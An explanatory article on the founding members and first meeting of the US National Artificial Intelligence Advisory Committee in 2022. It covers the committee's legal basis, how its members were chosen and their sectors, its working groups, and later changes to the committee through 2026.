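# The founding members and first meeting of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, 2022

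## How the committee was set up and its members chosen

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US president on artificial intelligence. Congress ordered its creation in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 and set up a coordinated federal effort on AI called the National AI Initiative. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the 27 founding members in April 2022, and they first met on 4 May. They came from companies, universities and civil society groups. The balance of this mix depended partly on the selection rules, which left most of the decision to one official, the Secretary of Commerce.

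### What kind of body it is

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, gives the committee administrative support. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, which a Commerce official signed on 13 September 2021, the committee functions "solely as an advisory body", so it cannot make rules or give orders to an agency. Members receive no pay, though the government may cover their travel. NIST expected to spend about $300,000 a year on running the committee, plus the time of one and a half staff.

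The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law on outside panels, governs the committee's work. Under the U.S. Code (2024) chapter that now contains it, officials decide every matter on which a panel gives advice. NAIAC has little leverage beyond a reporting requirement. When a committee that advises the president submits a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action will follow, or why none will.

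FACA also requires the committee to work in the open. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which litigates under the law, lists the main obligations in its *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. A panel must file a charter, announce its meetings in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), admit the public or take its comments, and publish minutes and records. An earlier AI panel, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had resisted. EPIC sued in 2019, and after two rulings in EPIC's favour the commission had to hold public meetings and release thousands of pages. Congress avoided a repeat of that dispute by requiring the Secretary, in the 2020 Act, to charter NAIAC under FACA. It exempted the committee only from FACA's section 14, under which advisory panels normally expire after two years unless renewed.

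A designated federal officer, who is a NIST employee, calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the meeting. The committee must meet at least twice a year. A quorum is a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter being discussed, so 14 members were needed when none of the 27 had a conflict.

Under FACA, a panel's membership should also be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", which is the standard critics usually apply. Congress first instructed its own committees to follow this standard when drafting laws that create panels, then extended it to the president and agency heads "to the extent they are applicable". The provision has no formula for measuring balance.

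### The 13 duties

Section 5104 of the 2020 Act, now the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, has a list of 13 subjects for recommendations to the president and to the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. They fall roughly into five groups:

- The Initiative itself (five duties): progress towards its goals, whether it needs updating, how it divides money and activity, how officials manage it, and whether its strategic plan is helping to keep the United States in the lead.
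- Competitiveness and science (two duties): how American leadership and investment in AI compare internationally, and the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence".
- Workers, public services and regions (three duties): job displacement and retraining, the use of AI in government operations such as health care and disaster recovery, and opportunities for urban, Tribal and rural communities.
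- Law and society (two duties): whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues, and who is responsible when an AI system violates existing law.
- International cooperation (one duty): research, standards and compatible regulation with allies.

Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though section 5104 does not define it. The phrase appears in the statute, the charter and the call for nominations. Commerce's two press releases, of September 2021 and April 2022, omit it and describe the duty as covering only "the state of science around AI".

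Congress also told the committee's chair to establish a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement, to cover bias (including in facial recognition), data security, the adoption of AI by police and security agencies, and legal standards. Under the statute this subcommittee advises the president, but the charter allows it to do so only through the full committee, which must first deliberate on its recommendations and adopt them.

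### From the statute to the 27 names

Congress told the Commerce Secretary to establish the committee in consultation with six other officials: the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the secretaries of defense, energy and state, the attorney general, and the director of national intelligence. The consultation requirement applies to setting up the committee, but the Secretary alone has the power to appoint its members. The Secretary must also seek and consider recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofit organizations, scientists, and the defense and law enforcement communities, but does not have to follow them.

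As for who should sit on the committee, section 5104 calls for members representing "broad and interdisciplinary expertise and perspectives". It then names the places these should come from:

- universities and other academic bodies
- businesses from a range of industries
- nonprofits and civil society groups, among them organisations that work for civil rights and for the rights of disabled people
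- the federal government's own laboratories

The committee must also be geographically diverse, and its members must be qualified to advise on a range of subjects, including research, ethics, security and commercial application.

The Act sets neither numbers nor proportions for the categories of NAIAC members. Congress did set quotas in the next section, which created a task force to plan a shared national resource for AI research and fixed its membership at 12, with four members each from government, universities and private organisations. NAIAC's list of categories also follows the word "including", so it is arguable whether every category needed a member. This left the Secretary wide discretion and makes it hard to prove that the eventual roster broke the letter of the Act.

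The public part of the process began on 8 September 2021. In a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the new body and invited "top-level candidates". The formal notice appeared the same day as the Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021). It repeated the statutory categories and added several terms that Congress had not set:

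- The committee would have at least nine members.
- Members would serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row before a year's break.
- Members would have "established records of distinguished service" and be eminent in their fields.
- The Secretary would pick the chair and vice chair from among the members, for two years each.

Each nomination letter had to state the candidate's field of eminence and whether the candidate wanted a seat on the committee, the law enforcement subcommittee or both. Letters were due by 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 25 October.

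NIST spokeswoman Jennifer Huergo said the agency had received more than 65 submissions in just over a week, according to Nextgov's *Nominations for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Are Flowing In* (2021). She said NIST would receive the nominations and submit candidates to the Secretary, who would consider and appoint them. A footnote in the committee's Year One report gives the final figure as 487 "unique timely nominations" (NAIAC, 2023). If all 487 were candidates for the main committee, about one in 18 got a seat. The true odds were probably somewhat better, since the same call covered the subcommittee and the footnote does not separate the two.

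Officials then vetted the people they had selected. NAIAC described security and conflict-of-interest reviews, and said each candidate submitted a financial disclosure statement and certified that they were not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent. Members also had to be US citizens, a condition that appears in neither the call nor the charter. The charter had allowed for full-time federal employees, but the Year One report excludes them, so government employees at federal laboratories could not serve.

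Commerce announced the appointments in a release that NIST also posted, dated 14 April 2022, as *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The committee was three times the minimum size. The release describes the members as "nominated by the public" and gives each one's affiliation. It does not explain individual choices or identify who nominated whom, so an outsider cannot tell from it how the Secretary weighed one category against another.

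All 27 members received three-year terms that would end together in 2025. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* of September 2024, which renewed the original charter, addressed this by allowing one-year and two-year terms, and capped the membership at 35. The committee's more recent status is unclear. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, still invites nominations, and offers a list of current members only by email request.

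### Individual experts or representatives of an interest

Under the charter, the Secretary could appoint an outsider to the committee either as a special government employee, chosen for individual expertise and experience, or as a representative member, chosen to represent a specific interest such as an industry.

A month before the appointments, Commerce lawyers explained the difference between special government employees and representatives in a slide briefing, *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2022). Special government employees exercise "their own individual best judgment on behalf of the Government", and the department expects them to deliberate free of conflicts of interest. Representatives present the views of an outside group, such as an industry sector or labour unions, and the department expects them to "represent a particular bias".

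Special government employees must file a financial disclosure report and stay out of any matter in which they, a spouse, a minor child or an employer has a financial interest. These rules apply even to unpaid members, and even on days when they do no government work. Representatives are not government employees. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2025), the only ethics rules that apply to them are bans on misusing government resources, inside information or their government affiliation.

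The April 2022 announcement does not state the capacity in which the founding members served. In its Year One report, NAIAC stated that the government asked each member to serve as a special government employee, which is consistent with the financial disclosures and lobbying certifications. The report wrongly attributes this status and the nine-member minimum to the statute, but section 5104 contains neither. The minimum comes from the charter and the call, both of which left the capacity to be decided member by member. This error about the legal source is little reason to doubt the practice, although "asked to serve" does not quite establish that all 27 members were appointed in that capacity.

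Technology executives, trade unionists and civil rights advocates on the committee therefore served, in law, as individual advisers and did not speak for their organizations. This is slightly at odds with the Act's wording, which refers to members "representing" perspectives from companies and civil society.

The conflict rules apply only to a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific parties or on an identifiable class such as an industry, so they do not cover broad policy. The 2025 briefing details a further exception for members of advisory committees. If the committee discussed rules for the whole cloud-computing industry, a member who worked for a cloud company could take part, provided that the job was the member's only stake and the rules would affect the employer no differently from its rivals. The exception would not cover a member who owned shares in the employer,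 or a discussion of whether to award the employer a contract. Most of the 13 duties concern general national policy, so the rules would seldom have required a company's employee to sit out a discussion.

In June 2010 President Barack Obama told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees in any capacity. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later issued revised guidance that limited the ban to people who serve in an "individual capacity", including special government employees. A registered lobbyist may still serve as a representative. The call for nominations contained the narrower ban, but if every founding member was a special government employee, the ban in effect covered every seat on this committee. It applies only to registered lobbyists, so an unregistered executive who handles government policy for a company or a trade association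 could still be eligible.

### A report due before there were members

Section 5104 required the committee to send its first report to the president and Congress within a year of 1 January 2021, but Congress set no deadline for appointing the committee's members. It allowed 120 days for appointing the research task force in the next section of the Act. The same limit for NAIAC would have put members in place by 1 May 2021, eight months before the report was due.

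Commerce instead opened nominations less than four months before the one-year deadline for the first report and closed them less than ten weeks before it. The call for nominations and the charter both repeated the deadline, but neither explained how a committee without members could meet it. The report is dated May 2023 and was announced on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). That made it more than 16 months late, although the 27 members were not appointed until 103 days after the deadline.

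## The 27 founding members and where they came from

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's release of 14 April 2022, Don Graves, the deputy secretary of commerce, called responsible AI development "instrumental to our strategic competition with China", while Alondra Nelson, who headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke of ethical development, access to jobs and education, and civil rights. Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022), a news story from the same day, described the members as people "from across the private sector and academia", which left out the nonprofits, although they supplied as many members as the universities.

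### The roster by sector

Twelve members came from companies, one from a software trade association, seven from universities and seven from nonprofits. This count puts each member in one sector, based on the affiliation Commerce listed on the day of appointment, and ignores earlier jobs, second posts, board seats and sources of funding. The last column of the table gives the organisation's main business or, for academics, the member's field.

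| Member | Affiliation, 14 April 2022 | Sector | Business or field |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Manyika (vice chair) | Google | Company | Search, cloud computing and AI |
| Sayan Chakraborty | Workday | Company | Personnel and finance software |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | Company | AI development |
| Paula Goldman | Salesforce | Company | Customer-management software |
| Ashley Llorens | Microsoft | Company | Software, cloud computing and AI |
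| Haniyeh Mahmoudian | DataRobot | Company | Machine learning software |
| Christina Montgomery | IBM | Company | Business computing and AI |
| Liz O'Sullivan | Parity | Company | Algorithm auditing |
| Navrina Singh | Credo AI | Company | AI governance software |
| Swami Sivasubramanian | Amazon Web Services | Company | Cloud computing |
| Keith Strier | NVIDIA | Company | AI chips |
| Reggie Townsend | SAS Institute | Company | Analytics software |
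| Victoria Espinel | BSA: The Software Alliance | Trade association | Represents software companies |
| David Danks | University of California, San Diego | University | Data science and philosophy |
| Daniel E. Ho | Stanford University | University | Law and political science |
| Ayanna Howard | The Ohio State University | University | Robotics and engineering |
| Jon Kleinberg | Cornell University | University | Computer science |
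| Ramayya Krishnan | Carnegie Mellon University | University | Management science |
| Frederick L. Oswald | Rice University | University | Workplace psychology |
| Frank Pasquale | Brooklyn Law School | University | Law |
| Miriam Vogel (chair) | EqualAI | Nonprofit | Reducing bias in AI |
| Zoë Baird | Markle Foundation | Nonprofit | Charitable foundation |
| Yll Bajraktari | Special Competitive Studies Project | Nonprofit | US competitiveness in technology |
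| Amanda Ballantyne | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Nonprofit | Trade unions |
| Susan Gonzales | AIandYou | Nonprofit | AI education for marginalised communities |
| Janet Haven | Data & Society Research Institute | Nonprofit | Social research on technology |
| Trooper Sanders | Benefits Data Trust | Nonprofit | Access to public benefits |

Two of these placements are debatable. The AFL-CIO is counted among the nonprofits, but it is a federation of trade unions, and counting labour separately would reduce the nonprofit total by one. BSA has its own line because it represents software companies but is not one itself. Counting it as industry would give industry 13 of the 27 seats, or 48%.

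No member came directly from a federal laboratory, although the Act lists such laboratories as one source of members. Chakraborty and Howard had both previously worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

### What kinds of company had seats

Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and IBM are large suppliers of the models, chips or cloud services that other businesses use to build AI products. Workday, Salesforce and SAS are established sellers of business software. The other four were younger firms. Anthropic developed AI models, DataRobot sold tools for building them, and Credo AI and Parity worked on AI governance and auditing.

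Counting these firms together as "industry" hides differences in what they wanted from government. For instance, a rule requiring companies to audit their AI systems would probably bring customers to Credo AI and Parity but raise costs for the large suppliers.

It also doesn't show what the members did at work. According to the biographies in NAIAC's Year One report (2023), Goldman was Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, Mahmoudian was DataRobot's global AI ethicist, Montgomery chaired IBM's AI ethics board, and Townsend directed data ethics at SAS. Counting the heads of Credo AI and Parity, six of the 12 company members had jobs centred on the responsible use of AI. Others worked more closely on products. Chakraborty led product and technology at Workday, and Sivasubramanian ran data and machine learning services at Amazon's cloud business.

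OpenAI, Meta and Apple had no seat, although Clark was a former policy director of OpenAI and Gonzales had led community engagement for policy at Meta. OpenAI's absence looks odder now than it did in April 2022, seven months before the company released ChatGPT.

### Who funds and governs three of the nonprofits

The seven nonprofit seats deserve scrutiny because nonprofits can depend on companies for money or board members. EqualAI is the most important to examine because its president chaired the committee.

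EqualAI began in 2018 to reduce unconscious bias in AI. LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022) describes it as independent but "supported by corporate members from the tech industry", and names Verizon, SAS and LivePerson itself, which sells customer-service software, as members. EqualAI's *Leadership* page lists seven board members: Vogel, Gonzales, two LivePerson executives, and one person each from Salesforce, SAS and the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios.

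Some of these ties came after Commerce had chosen Vogel. EqualAI (2022) announced on 31 May that Townsend was joining its board and SAS was becoming a corporate member. The Salesforce director followed on 26 July (EqualAI, *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect of Ethical AI Practice for Salesforce*, 2022). LivePerson had been involved for longer, as a founding member of EqualAI. The leadership page is undated but must be later than July 2022, because it lists Baxter. It also lists Espinel of BSA as a senior adviser, so four of the committee's founding members (Vogel, Gonzales, Townsend and Espinel) held positions at EqualAI at the same time.

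The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) makes recommendations on how the United States can stay competitive in AI and other technologies. Both SCSP and its parent, the Schmidt Innovation Fund, are private foundations, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was Google's chief executive and chairman from 2001 to 2011, according to his SCSP profile. Bajraktari was previously executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt also chaired.

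SCSP therefore depended on a former technology executive's foundation, which is a weaker tie to the industry than corporate membership, though Schmidt still had a stake in the industry. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group critical of Schmidt, has written that he drew conflict-of-interest questions by investing in American AI companies while urging the government to spend more on AI. SCSP is open about who controls it.

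The Markle Foundation is harder to classify. Commerce gave only the foundation's name, and Baird had left the committee before it published its members' biographies, so neither document gives a reason to move her seat to industry. The last row of the next table shows the effect of doing so.

| What counts as industry | Industry seats | Share of 27 | Nonprofit seats left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 12 | 44% | 7 |
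| Also BSA | 13 | 48% | 7 |
| Also EqualAI | 14 | 52% | 6 |
| Also SCSP | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Also Markle, if it had similar ties | 16 | 59% | 4 |

Industry therefore had a majority only if the chair, Vogel of EqualAI, is counted as an industry member. EqualAI's governance is a fairly strong reason to count her that way, since five of its seven listed directors worked for companies or a trade group. Her own background makes the case weaker, because she had spent much of her career in government. It is safest to say that industry held about half the seats. Universities held seven under every version of the count.

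### Six of the members

Miriam Vogel came to AI through law. She had worked in all three branches of the federal government, including as associate deputy attorney general at the Justice Department and acting director of justice and regulatory affairs at the White House. At EqualAI she worked on how companies should govern their AI systems. She had also taught technology law at Georgetown University.

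James Manyika, the vice chair, was Google's senior vice president for technology and society. He has degrees from Oxford, including a doctorate, in AI, mathematics and computer science. He had led research on technology and the economy at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. By the time of the Year One report, he was also running Google Research.

Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and was the only member from a company whose main business was developing general AI models. His background was in policy. He co-chaired a working group on AI and computing power at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and wrote *Import AI*, a newsletter with more than 25,000 readers.

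Janet Haven ran Data & Society, an independent institute that studies how data-driven and automated technologies affect people, especially marginalised groups. Before that she spent more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations, where she oversaw grants on technology and civil society. She brought the committee knowledge of the harms AI systems cause in use.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor of law and political science, directed the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab. He specialized in how government agencies work in practice. The Year One report's account of how agencies had neglected earlier orders on AI draws on *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui. By one of the report's measures, 36 of 40 agencies had not published a required plan.

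Christina Montgomery, a lawyer, chaired IBM's AI ethics board and oversaw its global privacy programme. She had earlier been the company's cybersecurity counsel and corporate secretary. She had experience turning principles into internal rules at a very large firm. She also sat on an AI commission run by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

### Departures and additions, 2023 to 2025

The Year One report of May 2023 lists 26 of the 27 founding members, leaving out Baird. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists 23, with Bajraktari, Chakraborty and Pasquale also missing. The committee's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), as of January 2025, gives the end of Chakraborty's service as January 2024 and Pasquale's as February. It does not list Baird or Bajraktari.

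Of the four members who left, two came from nonprofits, one from a university and one from a company. Their departures gave industry a narrow majority. By May 2024, companies and BSA together held 12 of the 23 seats (52%), even on the strict count, which does not reclassify any nonprofits as industry.

In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced four additions, which brought the total back to 27:

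- Aneesh Chopra, chief strategy officer of the company Arcadia and the first US chief technology officer
- Christopher Howard, chief operating officer of Arizona State University
- Angie Cooper, executive vice president of Heartland Forward, who had worked on public policy for Walmart
- Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation and a former acting director of the federal government's personnel office

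None of them worked for a large AI developer. Cobert's appointment gave the committee a second member with a Markle background, after Baird's departure.

Some founding members changed jobs and kept their seats. By January 2025, Strier had moved from NVIDIA to AMD, a rival chipmaker, and Sanders had left Benefits Data Trust and founded Wise Whisper. This fits the appointment of members as individuals, since NVIDIA would presumably have kept a seat that belonged to it. Because members change jobs, the April 2022 affiliations become a less reliable guide to the committee each year.

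Vogel and Manyika led the committee for the founders' whole three-year term, a year longer than the call for nominations had set. Vogel still led it in early 2025, when members approved ten AI priorities for President Donald Trump's new administration. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reported that these included a national AI literacy campaign and more money for NIST's AI Safety Institute. By then, the link to members' biographies on the committee's website led to the main White House site.

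The founding members' terms ended in April 2025. A Federal Register (2025) notice due for publication on 18 April invited nominations to several NIST advisory committees, including this one.

### The committee in 2026

The committee still exists in law. Its September 2024 charter runs for four years, and under it NIST planned to spend about $750,000 a year on the committee, up from $300,000 in the first charter. *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists the committee among ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. The review describes formal roles, so the listing doesn't show that the committee has been active recently.

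NIST has also adapted the committee's remit to the new administration. In an undated call for nominees, NIST wrote that members might advise on subjects in America's AI Action Plan, such as AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. The White House issued the plan in July 2025. The committee's NIST page has the same wording and, as of July 2026, still listed no meetings.

In March 2026 Trump appointed the first members of another panel, his President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). One of its two chairs is his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, so the president has another formal source of outside advice on AI.

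NAIAC may not have enough members to function. On the January 2025 list, only the four people who joined in September 2024 have terms that extend into 2026, and those terms run until September 2027. Unless the Commerce Secretary has since reappointed some founders or added new people, the committee is five short of its nine-member minimum. The terms of the ten members of its law enforcement subcommittee ended in March 2026.

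## The first meeting on 4 May 2022

The committee met for the first time on Wednesday 4 May 2022, 20 days after Commerce announced its members. At this organising session, members heard from five senior officials, divided their work among five groups and spent some time on questions from the public. They made their first formal recommendations a year later, in the Year One report.

### The plan and the speakers

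NIST's notice in the Federal Register (2022), published on 19 April, scheduled the meeting for 1 to 3 p.m. Eastern Time. Members could attend at the Commerce Department's headquarters in Washington or online. The public could only watch a webcast and had to register by 28 April. Anyone with a comment or question had to send it in writing by the same date.

According to the notice, members would discuss how to organise themselves to cover eight subjects from the Act, including US competitiveness, the workforce and the oversight of AI systems. They would also establish the law enforcement subcommittee that the Act required and spend about 15 minutes on public comments and questions.

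The Department of Commerce's press release from the same day, *Commerce Department Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, describes a meeting that roughly followed this plan. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, introduced the 27 members, and Vogel and Manyika led a discussion of how the committee would work. The five speeches and 27 introductions probably left little of the two hours for debate.

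Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the most specific requests. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she told members that "the stakes are too high" for them just to attend meetings. She asked for strategies to promote and speed up beneficial uses of AI, and for help to "figure out how we regulate AI". In her reported remarks, she did not favor any particular kind of regulation.

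Raimondo also wanted the United States to work with its allies on technical standards, the shared specifications that countries and companies negotiate in international bodies. "I am so worried about China overtaking tech standard-setting bodies," she said, according to FedScoop's *National AI Advisory Committee establishes 5 working groups*. She planned to use the committee's suggestions in talks at the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and in talks on an economic initiative with Indo-Pacific countries, so that any agreed standards would fit American values.

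The committee acted fairly directly on the second request. In its Year One report, NAIAC recommended promoting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in other countries. It was slower to address regulation. Its first document devoted to the subject came out in July 2023, and NAIAC lists it as "non-decisional", separately from its recommendations.

The other four officials covered more general ground:

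- Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, spoke about AI's opportunities and risks, and hoped the committee's advice would advance economic equity.
- Alondra Nelson, acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about equal access to the benefits of AI and about reducing its risks.
- Locascio described NIST's support for the committee and its work on measurements and standards that build trust in technology.
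- Lynne Parker, director of the National AI Initiative Office, explained what her office did and said researchers needed more access to resources for AI work.

Outside experts first spoke at the second meeting, in October 2022, when the committee held a panel on each working group's subject. The 15 panellists included the president of a teachers' union, a former congressman and an EU envoy.

### The five working groups and their leads

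Vogel announced five working groups. The Year One report matches each group to numbered duties in the Act. Together the groups cover all 13 duties, with six in one group and one in another.

| Working group | Task | Duties | Lead on 4 May 2022 | Lead's sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Trustworthy AI | How to develop, evaluate and govern trustworthy systems | 2 | Victoria Espinel, BSA | Trade association |
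| Leadership in Research and Development | Long-term US investment in AI research | 2 | Ayanna Howard, Ohio State; Ashley Llorens, Microsoft | University; company |
| Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | Training, education and opportunity in all regions | 2 | Trooper Sanders, Benefits Data Trust | Nonprofit |
| U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness | How the government organises and coordinates its AI work | 6 | Yll Bajraktari, Special Competitive Studies Project | Nonprofit |
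| International Cooperation | Common policy and standards with allies, and lower trade barriers | 1 | Zoë Baird, Markle Foundation | Nonprofit |

Vogel and Manyika sat on all five groups. Each of the other 25 members joined two, and FedScoop reported that the assignments reflected members' stated interests and expertise. The groups gathered information and drafted material for the full committee to debate, but they could not advise the president directly. This work gave the group leads some influence over what reached the committee.

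Three of the six leads came from nonprofits, and one each from a company, a trade association (BSA) and a university. Companies and BSA therefore had a third of these posts, compared with 48% of the committee's seats. Counting Bajraktari's organisation as industry would raise industry's share of the leads to half.

Espinel's post deserves the most attention because her group dealt with ethics, safety and legal accountability, and she ran a trade association whose member companies would have to comply with any new rules. But she had also spent a decade working in the White House under presidents of both parties.

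FedScoop described Bajraktari's group as a response to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, though the group's formal remit was mostly administrative. Bajraktari said that better coordination among agencies would help the country "stay ahead in all the elements of the AI competition".

Baird led the international group for about five months. She resigned in October 2022 to take a job at the Commerce Department, which had appointed her to the committee, and Keith Strier of NVIDIA replaced her as lead. Industry members then held three of the six lead posts. Strier's group was looking for ways to lower trade barriers, a subject of interest to NVIDIA, which sells chips abroad.

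The next table counts the groups' members as listed in the Year One report of May 2023. It treats BSA as industry. Vogel and Manyika are left out, and every other member appears twice.

| Working group | Industry | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Research and development | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Workforce | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Competitiveness | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| International cooperation | 5 | 3 | 2 |
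| All places | 24 | 14 | 10 |

Janet Haven of Data & Society sat on both the trustworthy AI group and the research group, and was the only nonprofit member of either. The other nonprofit members worked on jobs, competitiveness and international policy. Members' own interests helped decide the assignments, so the split is weak evidence that anyone meant to keep civil society away from the ethical questions. But it meant that the group drafting advice on those questions heard mainly from companies and academics.

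The committee later changed this structure. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, from June 2023, lists nine new focus areas, including generative AI and government procurement. By January 2025 the committee was back to five groups. Haven, Daniel Ho of Stanford and Christina Montgomery of IBM led the group on rights, trust and safety.

### What the public asked

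NIST's *Public Questions and Comments Received During Online Registration* (2022) has entries from 42 people. Twenty-seven of the entries are dated 28 April, the deadline, and one is dated three days later.

More than half of the 42 worked for companies or as consultants. Ten worked in the US federal government, including four at the Department of Veterans Affairs and one in a senator's office. The rest came from nonprofits and associations, universities, and public bodies in Canada and Europe. No major civil rights organisation wrote in. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of such groups, first appears in the committee's list of comments in February 2023.

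Colleagues of committee members sent four questions. Three came from NVIDIA employees, one of whom, Landon Davidson, seems to have worked in the part of the company that Strier ran. Davidson asked how much the committee would discuss national AI infrastructure that combined commercial cloud services with government-controlled computing, a subject in which a chipmaker has a clear commercial interest. The fourth question, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, was "What does success look like for the Committee?"

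The most common themes were rules for AI and their alignment between countries, fairness, health care, and training for workers. One writer objected that the committee had no clinicians who worked in underserved communities. Others asked about patents, drones, autonomous weapons and whether AI research had shed light on consciousness. Three entries give a sense of the range:

- Timothy Wessels, a technical consultant, wrote that citizens needed protection from AI and asked whether members would press for "meaningful rules".
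- Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, asked how US companies could keep working with Chinese AI firms. Raimondo's remarks on China were about competition.
- Margeaux Spring, an accessibility engineer at CivicActions, asked what would prevent the overpolicing of marginalised communities. This was the only question about policing.

According to the Department of Commerce, Vogel and Manyika "addressed comments offered by the public", but its release does not identify the comments or give the answers. Fifteen minutes divided among 42 people is about 21 seconds each, so most cannot have received a proper reply.

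The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for public participation in AI policy, complained that the committee answered none of the more than 20 questions it received during one meeting. CAIDP's website does not identify the meeting, and the complaint appears above an entry for June 2023, so it is not good evidence about the 4 May 2022 meeting.

### The law enforcement subcommittee

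Accounts differ on when the subcommittee was established. The Commerce release states that Vogel "formally established" it during the session, but MeriTalk reported Vogel saying that the committee would establish it. NAIAC wrote in its Year One report that the chair "ratified the creation" of the subcommittee in May 2022 and that its members were appointed in April 2023. According to the subcommittee's own roadmap (NAIAC, 2024), it was established in the summer of 2023 and began work that August.

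These accounts are consistent if Vogel formally created the subcommittee on 4 May 2022 and it then had no members for about 11 months. It began work 15 months after the meeting. Nominations for the subcommittee had closed in October 2021, so a shortage of time to find candidates does not explain the gap. Commerce took about a year and a half after nominations closed to fill the ten seats, and none of the official accounts gives a reason.

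The ten members included an assistant chief of the Miami police, the head of AI at the data company Palantir, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and several academics. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO was the only one who also sat on the main committee.

The delay affected the committee's advice. Vogel and Manyika wrote in their opening letter to the Year One report that the report did not address AI in the criminal justice system, because Congress had given that subject to the subcommittee.

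The subcommittee's first document was the roadmap of February 2024, more than three years after the Act took effect. It covered three questions: whether a police AI tool works, what risks it creates for civil rights and liberties, and whether the public has enough notice and oversight. It also covered the harm from using AI too little, such as crimes that police fail to deter. By January 2025 the main committee had recommended narrowing an exception that let agencies leave "sensitive" law enforcement uses of AI out of public inventories.

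### Complaints about openness

CAIDP's criticism began before the committee's second meeting, held at Stanford University on 12 and 13 October 2022. In comments of 4 October, CAIDP (2022) objected that one week for the public to respond was "simply not enough". It asked for a public agenda that clearly described the topics, and for a chance to comment on the draft of the committee's first report.

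A letter of 28 October was much sharper. CAIDP accused the committee of failing to comply with FACA and made four requests:

- publish all documents that officials had prepared for members or made available to them
- give the public a meaningful opportunity to take part
- establish the law enforcement subcommittee
- justify hiring a contractor to write the committee's report, or have members write it themselves

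The complaint about records was partly right. CAIDP found on 13 October, more than five months after the first meeting, that the committee did not appear to have posted its meeting records or the public's comments. Some material does seem to have been online by then, since the Year One report links to a file of Graves's prepared remarks whose address includes the date 9 May 2022. But a speech is a small part of what FACA requires, and NIST should have been able to publish the public's questions easily because it already had them in writing.

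CAIDP's case about the subcommittee was strong in practice, regardless of what Vogel had formally done in May. The subcommittee had no members when CAIDP wrote the letter and would have none for about another five months.

The contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government. NIST announced on 21 July 2022 that it would give the institute a contract without competition. The tasks CAIDP quotes from the announcement included doing research, attending meetings, and drafting reports with the committee's "advice and recommendations". The committee would keep its formal authority to review and approve the results, but the institute could shape the advice by writing the first draft. CAIDP said it had found no justification for using a contractor.

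It is unclear how much the institute wrote. NAIAC credits the content of the Year One report to the five working groups, and the report's acknowledgements do not name the institute.

CAIDP asked for a formal response by 11 November 2022. It recorded none on its website, but noted there that the committee posted the four comments for the October meeting after receiving the letter. CAIDP added that comments for "the April meeting" were still missing, probably meaning the 4 May meeting, for which most commenters had written in April. NIST had published those by May 2023, when the Year One report linked to them.

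The dispute continued into 2023. In a statement to the committee on 3 March, CAIDP (2023) cited its October letter again and objected that the committee had released too little about its activities and its proposed recommendations around its third meeting, in February. The committee held that meeting at SAS Institute, which employed committee member Reggie Townsend.

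## Criticism of the balance of members, and the replies

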